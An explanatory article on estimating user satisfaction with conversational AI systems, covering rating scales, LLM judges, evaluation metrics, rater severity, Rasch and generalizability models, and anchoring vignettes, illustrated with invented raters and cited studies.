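# Calibrating User-Satisfaction Estimators to Individual Users and Raters in Conversational Systems

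## What a satisfaction estimator predicts, and from whose ratings

A satisfaction estimator is a model that uses the record of a conversation between a person and a conversational system to predict the satisfaction score that the conversation, or one reply in it, would receive. A conversational system is a program that people talk or write to in ordinary language, such as Amazon's Alexa, ChatGPT or a customer-service chatbot. Companies use estimators to monitor these systems, compare versions of them, and find conversations that went wrong.

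Satisfaction has to be estimated because few users give ratings. Zhao, Patterson and colleagues counted 6,616 questions and 212 ratings in one month for a chatbot in use at Amazon (*From Metrics to Meaning*). Park, Yuan and colleagues asked Alexa users "Did I answer your question?" at a sampling rate of 0.01%, because frequent requests annoy people (*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, 2020).

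A turn is one user utterance and the system's response. A turn-level rating scores a single response given the conversation so far, and a conversation-level rating covers the whole exchange. Many studies use a five-point scale. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a version in which 1 means very dissatisfied and not helpful, 3 means neutral, with some inspiration but too little detail, and 5 means very satisfied, with no obvious better response.

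Here is an invented conversation about a trip to Porto, with the scores that two users, Ana and Ben, might give if each had been the one asking.

| Turn | Request | Response | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A three-day plan for under €300 | A day-by-day plan without prices | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | The cost of that plan | An itemised budget of €280 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | A hotel near the station | Three hotels, one of them far away | 3 | 2 |
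| 4 | A replacement for the distant hotel | A closer hotel, no price given | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | The last train home on Sunday | A link to the railway's home page | 2 | 1 |

Ana might give the whole conversation a 4. Ben might give it a 2 because he still has no train time. A conversation-level score need not equal the average of the turn scores. In this example, Ben is stricter than Ana and rates each turn one point lower, but two people can also want different things from a response and so rank the same responses in a different order.

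Wang and colleagues count a turn as dissatisfied if its score is 3 or lower, which gives Ana two dissatisfied turns and Ben four. Other papers set the threshold differently. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) counts only scores below 3. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) sets the threshold at 3.5, chosen after an annotator read twenty written comments from each rating group. In that sample, 80% of the people who gave a 3 sounded dissatisfied, as did 40% of those who gave a 4, so even a fairly good score doesn't reliably indicate a satisfied user.

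### From PARADISE to LLM judges

In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed predicting satisfaction with spoken dialogue systems from things an evaluator can count. Their formula is

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here κ (kappa) measures task success. It compares the facts that user and system exchanged, such as the departure city, with the facts that the task required, and corrects for chance agreement. If 79.5% match where chance alone would give 7.9%, κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or about 0.78. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. The function $\mathcal{N}$ puts κ and the costs on a common scale by subtracting each measure's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To set the weights, the evaluator surveys users after their dialogues and runs a linear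 regression of their satisfaction ratings on success and costs.

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with hypothetical data for sixteen callers to two train-timetable systems. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78, and together they explained 92% of the variance in satisfaction. System A had higher task success (mean κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but needed 27 repair utterances on average, compared with 10 for System B. B scored higher overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Walker and colleagues add that once the weights are known, an evaluator can predict ratings instead of collecting them.

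Three of the sixteen callers completed the task with exactly 30 repair utterances. One gave a satisfaction score of 1 and the other two gave a 2. The fitted equation returns the same value for all three, so the difference between the callers ends up in the error term.

As chatbots grew more complex, hand-picked counts covered less of what happened in a dialogue, and the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) judged that PARADISE was by then used much less in practice. Researchers turned to models that learn from larger sets of scored dialogues. Bodigutla and colleagues had annotators score 30,500 Alexa turns and trained six kinds of model on features such as whether the user had rephrased a request. Choi and colleagues built a neural network that combines the words and characters of recent turns with 51 behavioural features, and trained it on conversations that Alexa users had rated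 themselves. It correctly predicted whether the user was satisfied or dissatisfied in 73% of 93 test conversations. Park and colleagues trained the same network design twice, once on users' own yes-or-no answers and once on the labels of outside annotators, who have to guess at the user's goal because they did not take part in the conversation.

These models give little indication of why a user was unhappy. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, addressed that with SPUR, a method that uses GPT-4 to write a scoring rubric and then to apply it. It has three steps:

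1. GPT-4 receives a conversation along with the fact that the user clicked "like" or "dislike", and lists up to three ways in which the user's own messages express satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these lists, in batches of 100, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. For Microsoft's Bing Copilot the signs include thanking the assistant and, on the other side, repeating a request.
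3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each sign is present and, if so, scores its likely effect from 1 to 10. The estimate is the sum of the satisfaction scores minus the sum of the dissatisfaction scores.

After learning from about 400 labelled Copilot conversations, SPUR classified 78.4% of test conversations correctly. GPT-4 without the learned rubric classified 76.6% correctly, so most of the performance came from the language model itself. The rubric mattered more when the product changed. On three sets of task-oriented dialogues, using a rubric learned from each set instead of the Copilot rubric raised the F1 score (explained below) by 13% on average. SPUR therefore adapts its rubric to each product but applies the same twenty items to every user of that product.

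By 2025 many researchers were prompting a language model, called an LLM judge, for a score directly. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a DeepSeek reasoning model to score the responses in real programming conversations from 1 to 5, with no scores from the users themselves. Human reviewers then looked for thanks or complaints in the users' next messages, and agreed with the model in over 87% of cases.

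Two works from 2026 refine the judge. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) computes a 1–5 score from the language model's internal activations instead of having it write a verdict. The method uses a regression fitted to 700 conversations scored by experts, and costs about $4 per 100,000 conversations, cheap enough to score all traffic. *SPLICE* (2026) applies an automatic prompt-rewriting method to a judge's rubric, searching for the wording that produces scores with the highest rank correlation with human ratings.

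### One conversation, one score

Nearly all of these methods assume that each conversation has a single satisfaction label. Lin and colleagues make this explicit by defining the task as learning a function $f: C \rightarrow y$ from a conversation $C$ to a satisfaction label $y$. If Ana rates a response 4 and Ben rates the same response 3, no function of the conversation alone can match both ratings. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 3.5, which is off by half a point for each of them, and a larger model or more training data will not reduce that error.

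The researchers know that people rate differently, and mostly deal with it before training. Bodigutla and colleagues average the ratings of three annotators. Choi and colleagues, who call user ratings "very subjective", reduce five scores to two classes. Sun and colleagues give their experts a shared rubric. When the ratings come from users, the disagreement isn't visible in the data, because each conversation has one participant and therefore one rating. Ana's 4 and Ben's 3 belong to different conversations, so the difference between them looks like random error.

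SPUR's rubric lists a long, complex answer that may overwhelm the user as one sign of dissatisfaction. GPT-4 has to judge this from the transcript, with no record of whether that user likes long answers.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the same assumption in how people validate LLM judges. The usual procedure collects several human ratings per item, merges them into a single "gold label", and prefers the judge that agrees with it most often. This works when each item has one correct rating, but it can pick the wrong judge when several ratings are defensible. Among five commercial models scoring the toxicity of text, the one this procedure selected performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer. Toxicity differs from satisfaction, but raters can reasonably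 disagree about both.

### How to measure agreement with the ratings

Suppose an estimator predicts 4, 5, 3, 4 and 2 for the five Porto turns. These predictions match Ana's ratings exactly. They also put the turns in the right order for Ben, but each is one point higher than his ratings of 3, 4, 2, 3 and 1. Whether that counts as a good result for Ben depends on the evaluation measure.

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and it gives the typical size of an error in points on the rating scale. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one two-point error and three exact predictions produce the same RMSE as four one-point errors.

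Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and true scores follow a straight line. Adding a point to every prediction doesn't change it. Spearman correlation does the same for ranks, so it ignores the distances between values. If the true scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the predictions are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, Spearman is 1 while Pearson is 0.80.

Quadratic weighted kappa applies PARADISE's kind of chance correction to an ordered scale. It weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the prediction and the score, so a four-point miss counts sixteen times as much as a one-point miss. The measure is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected if predictions and scores were unrelated. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

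F1 for dissatisfied turns depends only on whether the user's and the estimator's scores fall above or below the cut between 3 and 4. It combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged turns that the user scored 3 or lower) with recall $R$ (the share of turns the user scored 3 or lower that the estimator flagged) as $2PR/(P+R)$. The estimator correctly flags Ben's turns 3 and 5 but misses turns 1 and 4, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

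The table sets this estimator beside a useless one that predicts 3 for everything, both measured against Ben's scores.

| Measure | One point too high on every turn | 3 on every turn |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Pearson | 1.00 | undefined |
| Spearman | 1.00 | undefined |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0 |
| F1 for dissatisfied turns | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The two estimators have nearly the same RMSE, and the second, which is useless, has the higher F1 because most of Ben's turns are dissatisfied ones. Yet anyone who knew that Ben scores a point lower could correct the first by subtracting a point, while no such adjustment would make the second useful. The rank correlation that *SPLICE* maximises has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't change when a judge scores every turn a point too high.

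A published result may contain the same kind of error. Lin and colleagues tested a reward model, which scores responses during the training of a language model, as a satisfaction estimator on the Copilot data. It classified 34.6% of conversations correctly, and they concluded that such models cannot replace satisfaction estimators. But its weighted precision was 11.9%, which is what a model would get by putting every conversation into one class that makes up 34.6% of the test set. A badly placed cut-off would produce both figures even if the model ranked the conversations well.

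Most real data skew towards satisfied users, unlike Ben's ratings. *CAUSE*, a study of satisfaction estimation for task-oriented dialogue, describes current benchmarks as highly skewed in this direction, and in Wang and colleagues' collection 6,799 of 8,060 turns scored 4 or 5. An estimator that called every turn in that collection satisfactory would be right 84% of the time but would find no failures, which is why F1 is reported separately for the dissatisfied class.

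Pooling several users also hides whether an estimator can distinguish between responses to the same user. An estimator that ignores the responses and predicts each person's own average, 3.6 for Ana and 2.6 for Ben, has a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with their ten scores. Within-user agreement removes the effect of differences between users' averages by subtracting each user's average from both the predictions and the scores before comparing them. This estimator's predictions then all become zero.

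How well LLM judges do on these measures depends on whose ratings they have to match. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), models and human graders checked responses against the same written criteria, and the best model reached a kappa of 0.87. Sun and colleagues report 0.80 on a related chance-corrected measure of agreement with experts who shared a rubric. Wang and colleagues compared judges with the scores 90 users gave to responses in their own conversations, across 6,474 turns. A judge given no examples reached a Pearson correlation of 0.19, a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.18 and an F1 of 0.17. A SPUR-style judge did better on F1, at 0.30, but worse on the other two measures.

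The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, and Wang and colleagues ran their judges on a small model with 8 billion parameters. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the judges' inconsistency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) documents that a judge asked repeatedly to rate one response often changes its score. But the generic judges were also not told which of the 90 users had given the score they were predicting.

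## What a single rating is made of

A score of 3 out of 5 may mean that the assistant gave a mediocre answer. It may also come from a good answer in a form the user dislikes, or from a user who hardly ever gives more than a 3. At least six things go into one score:

- **Shared quality** is the part of a conversation's merit that all raters would recognise, such as whether the train time was correct.
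- **Preference** is what this person wants from a response, for example a short answer.
- **Expectation** is the standard the person brings to the conversation and compares it with.
- **Severity** is the person's tendency to give lower or higher scores than others to the same conversations.
- **Scale use** is how the person spreads scores over the available points.
- **Chance** covers whatever would change if the same person rated the same conversation again, such as mood or a misread sentence.

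*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides the differences between judges of dialogues into what they like, how they combine their likes and dislikes into an overall verdict, and how they turn that verdict into a number.

A simple model puts the parts together. Let $q_i$ be the shared quality of conversation $i$, $p_{ij}$ the value it gains or loses for rater $j$ because of that rater's preferences, and $e_{ij}$ chance. The value that the rater perceives is

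$$u_{ij} = q_i + p_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Nobody observes this value directly, which is why statisticians call it latent. The rater's severity $s_j$ shifts it down, and the rater's personal thresholds cut the result into scores. Rater $j$ gives score $k$ when

$$\tau_{jk} \le u_{ij} - s_j < \tau_{j,k+1}$$

where $\tau_{jk}$ is the point at which this rater moves from $k-1$ to $k$.

The difference between two raters' scores can vary even when the difference in their severity is constant. Suppose that Ana and Ben both move up to the next score at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and that severity is 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben. A conversation worth 4.2 gets a 4 from Ana and, because 4.2 − 1 is 3.2, a 3 from Ben. A conversation worth 5.8 gets a 5 from both, because 5.8 − 1 is 4.8 for Ben and Ana can't give a score above 5.

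Someone who gives only 4s and 5s has thresholds for 2, 3 and 4 below anything the assistant produces. Raising all of a rater's thresholds by one point has the same effect as raising the rater's severity by one point, so analysts fix the average of each rater's thresholds. Severity then describes where the thresholds lie overall, and scale use describes how far apart they are.

People may not differ much in how they space the steps of a scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of subjective survey answers, found that most respondents treat the steps as equal or nearly equal. But Ana and Ben are a full point apart even though both have evenly spaced thresholds.

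The model has no separate term for expectation. A user who expects more from every conversation may perceive less value in each, which lowers $u$, or may demand more before giving a 4, which raises $s$, and both produce the same scores.

### Three raters and four conversations

Suppose that Ana, Ben and a third person, Carla, rate the same four conversations.

| Rater | Conv. 1 | Conv. 2 | Conv. 3 | Conv. 4 | Average |
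|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |

Ben rates every conversation one point lower than Ana does, so a difference in severity accounts for all eight of their scores. Carla's average lies between theirs, but she rates conversation 2 highest and conversations 1 and 3 lowest. Her scores have a Pearson correlation of −0.64 with Ana's, so a difference in severity cannot explain them.

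Carla may want something different from a response, or she may have been distracted. Her four scores aren't enough to tell which, but a second set might be. If she rates the same conversations again two weeks later and gives 3, 5, 3 and 4, her ordering is stable and preference is the more likely explanation. If she gives 5, 4, 4 and 3, much of the first ordering was due to chance.

People sometimes change their answers when they label the same item again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 200 items from four language tasks, such as detecting offensive posts, and label them again after two weeks. The same person chose the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, only a little more often than two different people agreed (66.7%). The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, which probably makes people look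 less consistent than they usually are.

Other raters have been steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. The Spearman correlation between annotators for overall similarity was only 0.47, so different annotators must have ordered the pairs differently. However, "within one point" is a lenient test on a five-point scale, because Ana and Ben would count as consistent with each other.

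A stable ordering doesn't prove that Carla has different preferences. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates five causes of annotation problems: failure to follow the instructions, ambiguous instructions, too little information in the item, subjective judgment, and the wrong kind of annotator for the task. If the instructions didn't define "satisfied" and Carla took it to mean "the assistant was polite", she would make the same mistake both times.

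Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective when people disagree with each other but each person rates it consistently, and ambiguous or difficult when both agreement and consistency are low. Two experts then sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their sorting had no significant relation to the measured agreement, but on two of the four tasks the experts barely agreed with each other (kappas of 0.11 and 0.02). The null result may therefore be due to the experts' labels as much as to the proposal.

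Researchers seldom collect repeated ratings. In an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported them. When Harvey and colleagues asked about checking one's own work, one interviewee replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

The time between two ratings can also affect the second score. After a few minutes, a rater may remember the first score or still be in the same mood, and Hashemi and colleagues mention that mood could affect all of a judge's answers about one text. After two weeks, a user who has taken the trip to Porto knows whether the advice was good and may change the score for that reason.

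### Rasch models

Psychometrics, the study of measurement in testing, has long used models like this. The original Rasch model describes a test with right and wrong answers. It sets the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) equal to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The polytomous Rasch model, which allows more than two outcomes, extends this to rating scales by applying the same rule to each pair of neighbouring scores. A threshold is then the point at which two neighbouring scores are equally likely.

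The many-facet Rasch model adds the rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a version that, with the letters from above, reads

$$\log \frac{P_{ijdk}}{P_{ijd(k-1)}} = q_i - \delta_d - s_j - \tau_{jk}$$

Here $P_{ijdk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives conversation $i$ the score $k$ on dimension $d$, such as accuracy or coherence, and $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on that dimension. If there is only a single question about satisfaction, the model doesn't need $\delta_d$. The parameters are measured in logits, and a difference of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

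Take a conversation with $q = 1$, thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 for both raters, and severities of −1 for Ana and 1 for Ben. The model gives these probabilities:

| Score | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 21% |
| 3 | 21% | 56% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% |
| 5 | 21% | 1% |

The expected scores are 3.98 and 3.00, about a point apart. Unlike the simple model, this one has no separate term for chance, because it predicts probabilities instead of a definite score. Ben gives a 4 or a 5 about one time in five, so you can tell little from a single 4 about who gave it.

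Versions of the model differ in how much the thresholds can vary between raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one set of thresholds to all human raters, so it can't capture differences in how individuals use the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fit separate thresholds for each rater and measure the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds. A large standard deviation suggests that the rater keeps to the middle of the scale, because the thresholds for the extreme scores are far from the center.

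None of these versions has a term for preference. Each assigns a conversation one quality value for everybody, so Carla's unusual ordering counts as poor fit. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that the Rasch tradition deliberately keeps the model fixed and reads poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the thing being measured. This practice comes from the principle of invariance, which requires an instrument to work the same way whoever uses it. Invariance is a reasonable aim for hate speech, which they studied, but a doubtful one for satisfaction, because two users who want different things are both entitled to their scores.

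Sachdeva and Boudol also show that thresholds can reveal a problem even when raters agree. They had nine language models answer ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments. On the question about violence, the models agreed well (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure), but the thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean more of the thing measured. An estimator trained on such a scale could match the ratings closely and still treat a step from 3 to 4 as an improvement when it wasn't one.

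The basic models also assume that a rater is equally strict throughout. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists this as a weakness of existing versions, most of which keep severity constant across the people or texts being rated and ignore the order of rating. The assumption would fail for a user who has become stricter after getting used to a better assistant, or who is stricter about code than about recipes.

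### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory uses the same table of scores to estimate how much of the total variance comes from conversations, from raters and from their combinations. It does not estimate any individual rater's thresholds.

The twelve scores above have an average of 3.75, and their squared distances from it add up to 10.25. Differences between the conversations' averages account for 22.0% of this total, and differences between the raters' averages account for 19.5%. Neither explains the remaining 58.5%. Without Carla's scores, the conversations would account for 73% of the new total and the raters for the remaining 27%.

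The leftover part combines preference with chance, since each person rated each conversation once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which analyses scores from LLM judges, collects three runs of every judgment because noise cannot be measured from a single run. Twelve scores are also too few for a real analysis. The standard estimates correct each component for what the leftover variation alone would produce, and here both the conversation and rater components come out at zero.

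*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) applied the method to human ratings of emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Among the sources treated as random, the annotator accounted for 29.1% of the variance, the combination of annotator and sentence for 22.9%, the sentence for 7.3% and residual noise for 32.6%. In a separate breakdown of the total, the choice of language model, which the benchmark was supposed to measure, accounted for 0.7%. There were only three annotators, and leaving one out could move a model from third place to first or last.

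A decision study then uses the components to calculate how reliable a different design would be. Suppose that each conversation has its own group of $n$ raters. The share of the variance in average scores that reflects quality is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q + (\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{pe})/n}$$

where $\sigma^2_q$ is the variance of quality, $\sigma^2_s$ that of severity and $\sigma^2_{pe}$ that of preference and chance together. With invented values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, one rater per conversation gives a $G$ of 0.40 and three give 0.67. If the same raters score every conversation, severity shifts all the averages equally and no longer affects their ranking. The values then rise to 0.50 and 0.75.

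Whether to add raters or items depends on where the variance lies. In the emoji study, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and with three annotators no number of extra sentences would be enough. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two human raters and two writing tasks per student reached 0.81, and adding tasks increased reliability further. User satisfaction data look more like the emoji case, except that each conversation usually has one rater and no way to add another.

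The theory also requires the analyst to name the object of measurement. Variation in that object counts as signal, and all other variation counts as error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measures systems, so differences between test questions count as error there, but they would be the signal in a study of question difficulty.

### When a strict user and a poor conversation look the same

A model is identifiable if enough data of the kind available would determine its terms. The rating model is not identifiable from the usual satisfaction data, in which each conversation has one rating from its own user. If Ben gives a conversation a 2, its quality could be 2 and his severity 0, or its quality could be 3 and his severity 1, because adding the same amount to both terms doesn't change the predicted score. A thousand users who each rate one conversation provide a thousand scores for two thousand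 unknowns, and each additional user adds one score and two more unknowns.

More ratings per user help only in part. The 90 users in Wang and colleagues' comparison rated an average of 72 turns each, enough to show how each person spreads scores and which turns that person preferred. However, a user's low average may still come from either severity or poor responses. Attributing it to severity requires assuming that all users received equally good responses on average, which is false if some users ask harder questions or write vaguer requests and get worse responses as a result.

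Having several people rate each conversation makes it possible to separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the conversation, provided that the groups of raters overlap. If one group rates conversations 1 to 50 and another rates conversations 51 to 100, nobody can tell whether the second group is stricter or rated worse conversations. Hashemi and colleagues assigned each of 250 artificial dialogues to three judges drawn at random from a pool of 24, so that chains of shared dialogues connected the judges. The drawback of using several raters is that most of them did not take part in the conversation.

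Even a fairly rich dataset may not be enough to estimate every term in a rating model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. Many summaries had only one rater, though raters overlapped on the underlying articles. They could not estimate a model that included the source as an additional term, so they fitted each source separately. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of T5, the best model by raw average, and ahead of the summaries written by people. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, so the new ranking is weak evidence about which model writes better summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

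The table shows what each design can separate.

| Design | What it separates | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per conversation, one conversation per user | Nothing | All six parts |
| Many ratings per user | Scale use, and a user's better conversations from the worse ones | Severity and the average quality of that user's conversations |
| Several overlapping raters per conversation | Shared quality and severity | Preference and chance |
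| Repeated ratings by the same person | Chance and stable judgment | Preference and stable misunderstanding |
| Reference cases that everyone rates | Severity and scale use, even for users with no other conversation in common | Severity and expectation |

### Anchoring vignettes

Reference cases, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes, are the most practical of these designs for users who each have their own conversations. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* for questions that people in different countries interpret differently. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several invented people in short descriptions. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in these ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale.

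King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents also rated how much say five people in short vignettes had. All five lacked clean drinking water, and they ranged from Alison, whose preferred candidate is about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who cannot vote and "suffers in silence". In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican ones, even though Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party from power and nothing comparable had happened in China. The order reversed when the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses.

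The simplest correction records only where a person's own answer falls among the vignettes: below the lowest, equal to it, between the lowest and the next, and so on. With two vignettes and scores treated as continuous, King and colleagues also give a formula,

$$\mu = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

where $y$ is the person's own answer and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are that person's scores for the lower and higher vignette. Suppose that every user of an assistant rates two reference conversations, one poor and one good. Ana gives them 3 and 5 and her own conversation 4, and Ben gives them 2 and 4 and his own conversation 3. Both come out at 0.5, halfway between the reference cases. A user who gives the references 4 and 5 and their own conversation 4 comes out at 0, level with the poor one, although Ana's 4 meant something better.

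The correction relies on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. A user who rates other people's failed conversations leniently but their own harshly would violate it. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives a given vignette as being at the same level. Carla might violate this assumption by preferring the reference conversation that Ana and Ben consider poor. Reference conversations for satisfaction should therefore differ in ways that nearly everyone judges alike, such as whether the assistant answered the question at all.

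Judging by the response rates in the previous section, few users would probably agree to rate extra conversations. King and colleagues' statistical model needs vignette ratings from only a sample of people and predicts everyone else's thresholds from characteristics such as age, but it may not work well for individuals. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* found that differences in how evenly people space a scale were largely idiosyncratic and had little to do with sociodemographic traits. If the same is true of severity, Ben's age and country will be poor predictors of how strict he is.

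Annotation projects can use shared cases more easily because they pay their raters. The hate-speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol used contain 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each, and the scale for 11,143 annotators was based on these comments. To measure the severity of language models, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people, and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds.

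### Whether a demanding user's low score is a bias

Ratings alone cannot distinguish between two explanations for Ben's scores. He may be as satisfied as Ana but report more strictly, keeping the 5 for something exceptional. Or he may expect more from an assistant and be disappointed by conversations that please her. Reference conversations do not resolve this, because someone with high standards will probably rate those lower too. A correction based on them then removes the effect of his standards along with that of his reporting habit.

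One answer is that the low score is a bias to remove. Suppose two assistants hold equally good conversations, but 80% of the first one's users rate like Ben and 80% of the second one's users rate like Ana, with the rest rating like the other person. Ben's ratings average 3.25 and Ana's average 4.25, so the first assistant scores 3.45 and the second 4.05, a difference that comes entirely from who uses them. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument for benchmarks, where a system with a lenient judge can outrank one with a strict judge.

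King and colleagues cite an example from the economist Amartya Sen. The Indian state of Kerala has some of the country's longest lives and best education, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness, while people in Bihar, who have poor medical care and short lives, report very little illness. Using such reports to compare people's health requires correcting for the standards by which people judge their own health.

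The other answer is that the low score is a fact about the user. Unlike health, which exists apart from what people report and which doctors can check, satisfaction is a person's own reaction, and that reaction includes the standard they judge by. If Ben expected prices in his travel plan and didn't get them, he is dissatisfied, even if the same plan would have pleased Ana. Raising his 3 to a 4 would remove the turn from the list of dissatisfied turns and hide a failure the assistant could have repaired.

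Some economists doubt that there is an answer to whether Ben is "really" less satisfied than Ana. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) treats a reported life-satisfaction score as $R = r(H)$, where $H$ is the person's happiness and $r$ is an unknown function that rises with it. The paper notes that comparisons of $H$ between people are widely disputed, but that research rarely needs to compare two particular people. Evaluating an assistant often doesn't require this either. A company that wants to know whether an update helped Ben can compare his scores before and after it, as long as his standards haven't changed.

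Which answer applies depends on the object of measurement.

| Purpose of the estimate | Strict reporting | High expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing assistants | Remove | Usually remove |
| Finding out how satisfied a user is | Remove | Keep |
| Predicting the score a user will give | Keep | Keep |

Correcting ratings for users' expectations is usually appropriate, but not when the company created those expectations. If its advertising promises a perfect travel planner and users are disappointed, the correction would hide the product's failure to meet that promise.

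Severity helps predict scores, so an estimator should learn it. The middle row is the difficult one because an analyst must separate strict reporting from high expectations, which takes evidence other than ratings. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants rated described lives from 0 to 10 and also chose between gambles over those lives. One group chose first, to keep the rating scale from influencing its choices. With an assistant, the comparable evidence would be what people do after a conversation. If Ben's 3s come from disappointment, he should look for the answer elsewhere more often after a 3 than Ana does after a 4 for an equally good response, but if he only reports strictly, they should do so equally often.

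## How expectations, personality and the choice to rate affect scores

To find out why users score differently, researchers have to collect data besides the ratings, such as answers to personality questions or what users expected before the conversation. They also need to know how many users gave no rating.

### Personality

Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, tested whether personality affects ratings, using an experimental chatbot that talks about topics like films, news and pets and asks for a score from 1 to 5 at the end. To measure personality, the chatbot offered to tell users a story and stopped now and then to ask what they would have done, rather than giving them a questionnaire. In one scene, the narrator sees someone who looks sad but a friend isn't interested, and the chatbot asks, "Would you have gone over?" Two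 questions measured agreeableness, the tendency to be sympathetic and cooperative, and four measured extraversion. The researchers scored each answer 0, 1 or 2.

They had first tried the story on 96 crowdworkers who also filled in a standard personality questionnaire. The story scores explained 67% of the variance in the questionnaire scores for extraversion, but only 32% for agreeableness. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently several questions capture one trait and has a maximum of 1, was also low for agreeableness, at 0.42, compared with 0.90 for extraversion.

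The chatbot then offered the story to 760 users, of whom 307 later rated the conversation.

| | Accepted the story | Declined it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 532 | 228 |
| Users who gave a rating | 233 (44%) | 74 (32%) |
| Average rating | 3.63 | 3.00 |
| Average number of turns | 28.1 | 16.5 |

The difference in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.001). The difference in length comes from the story, which takes 11 turns. Without it, both groups talked for about 17 turns.

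Of the 233 users who accepted the story and gave a rating, 195 had answered the personality questions clearly enough to score. Each additional point of agreeableness went with a rating 0.316 higher (p = 0.02), which would put the most agreeable users about 0.6 points above the least agreeable. The coefficient for extraversion was 0.215 but was not significant (p = 0.098). Together, the two traits explained 4.5% of the variance in ratings. An estimator given both traits would make errors only about 2% smaller than one that predicted the average rating for every user.

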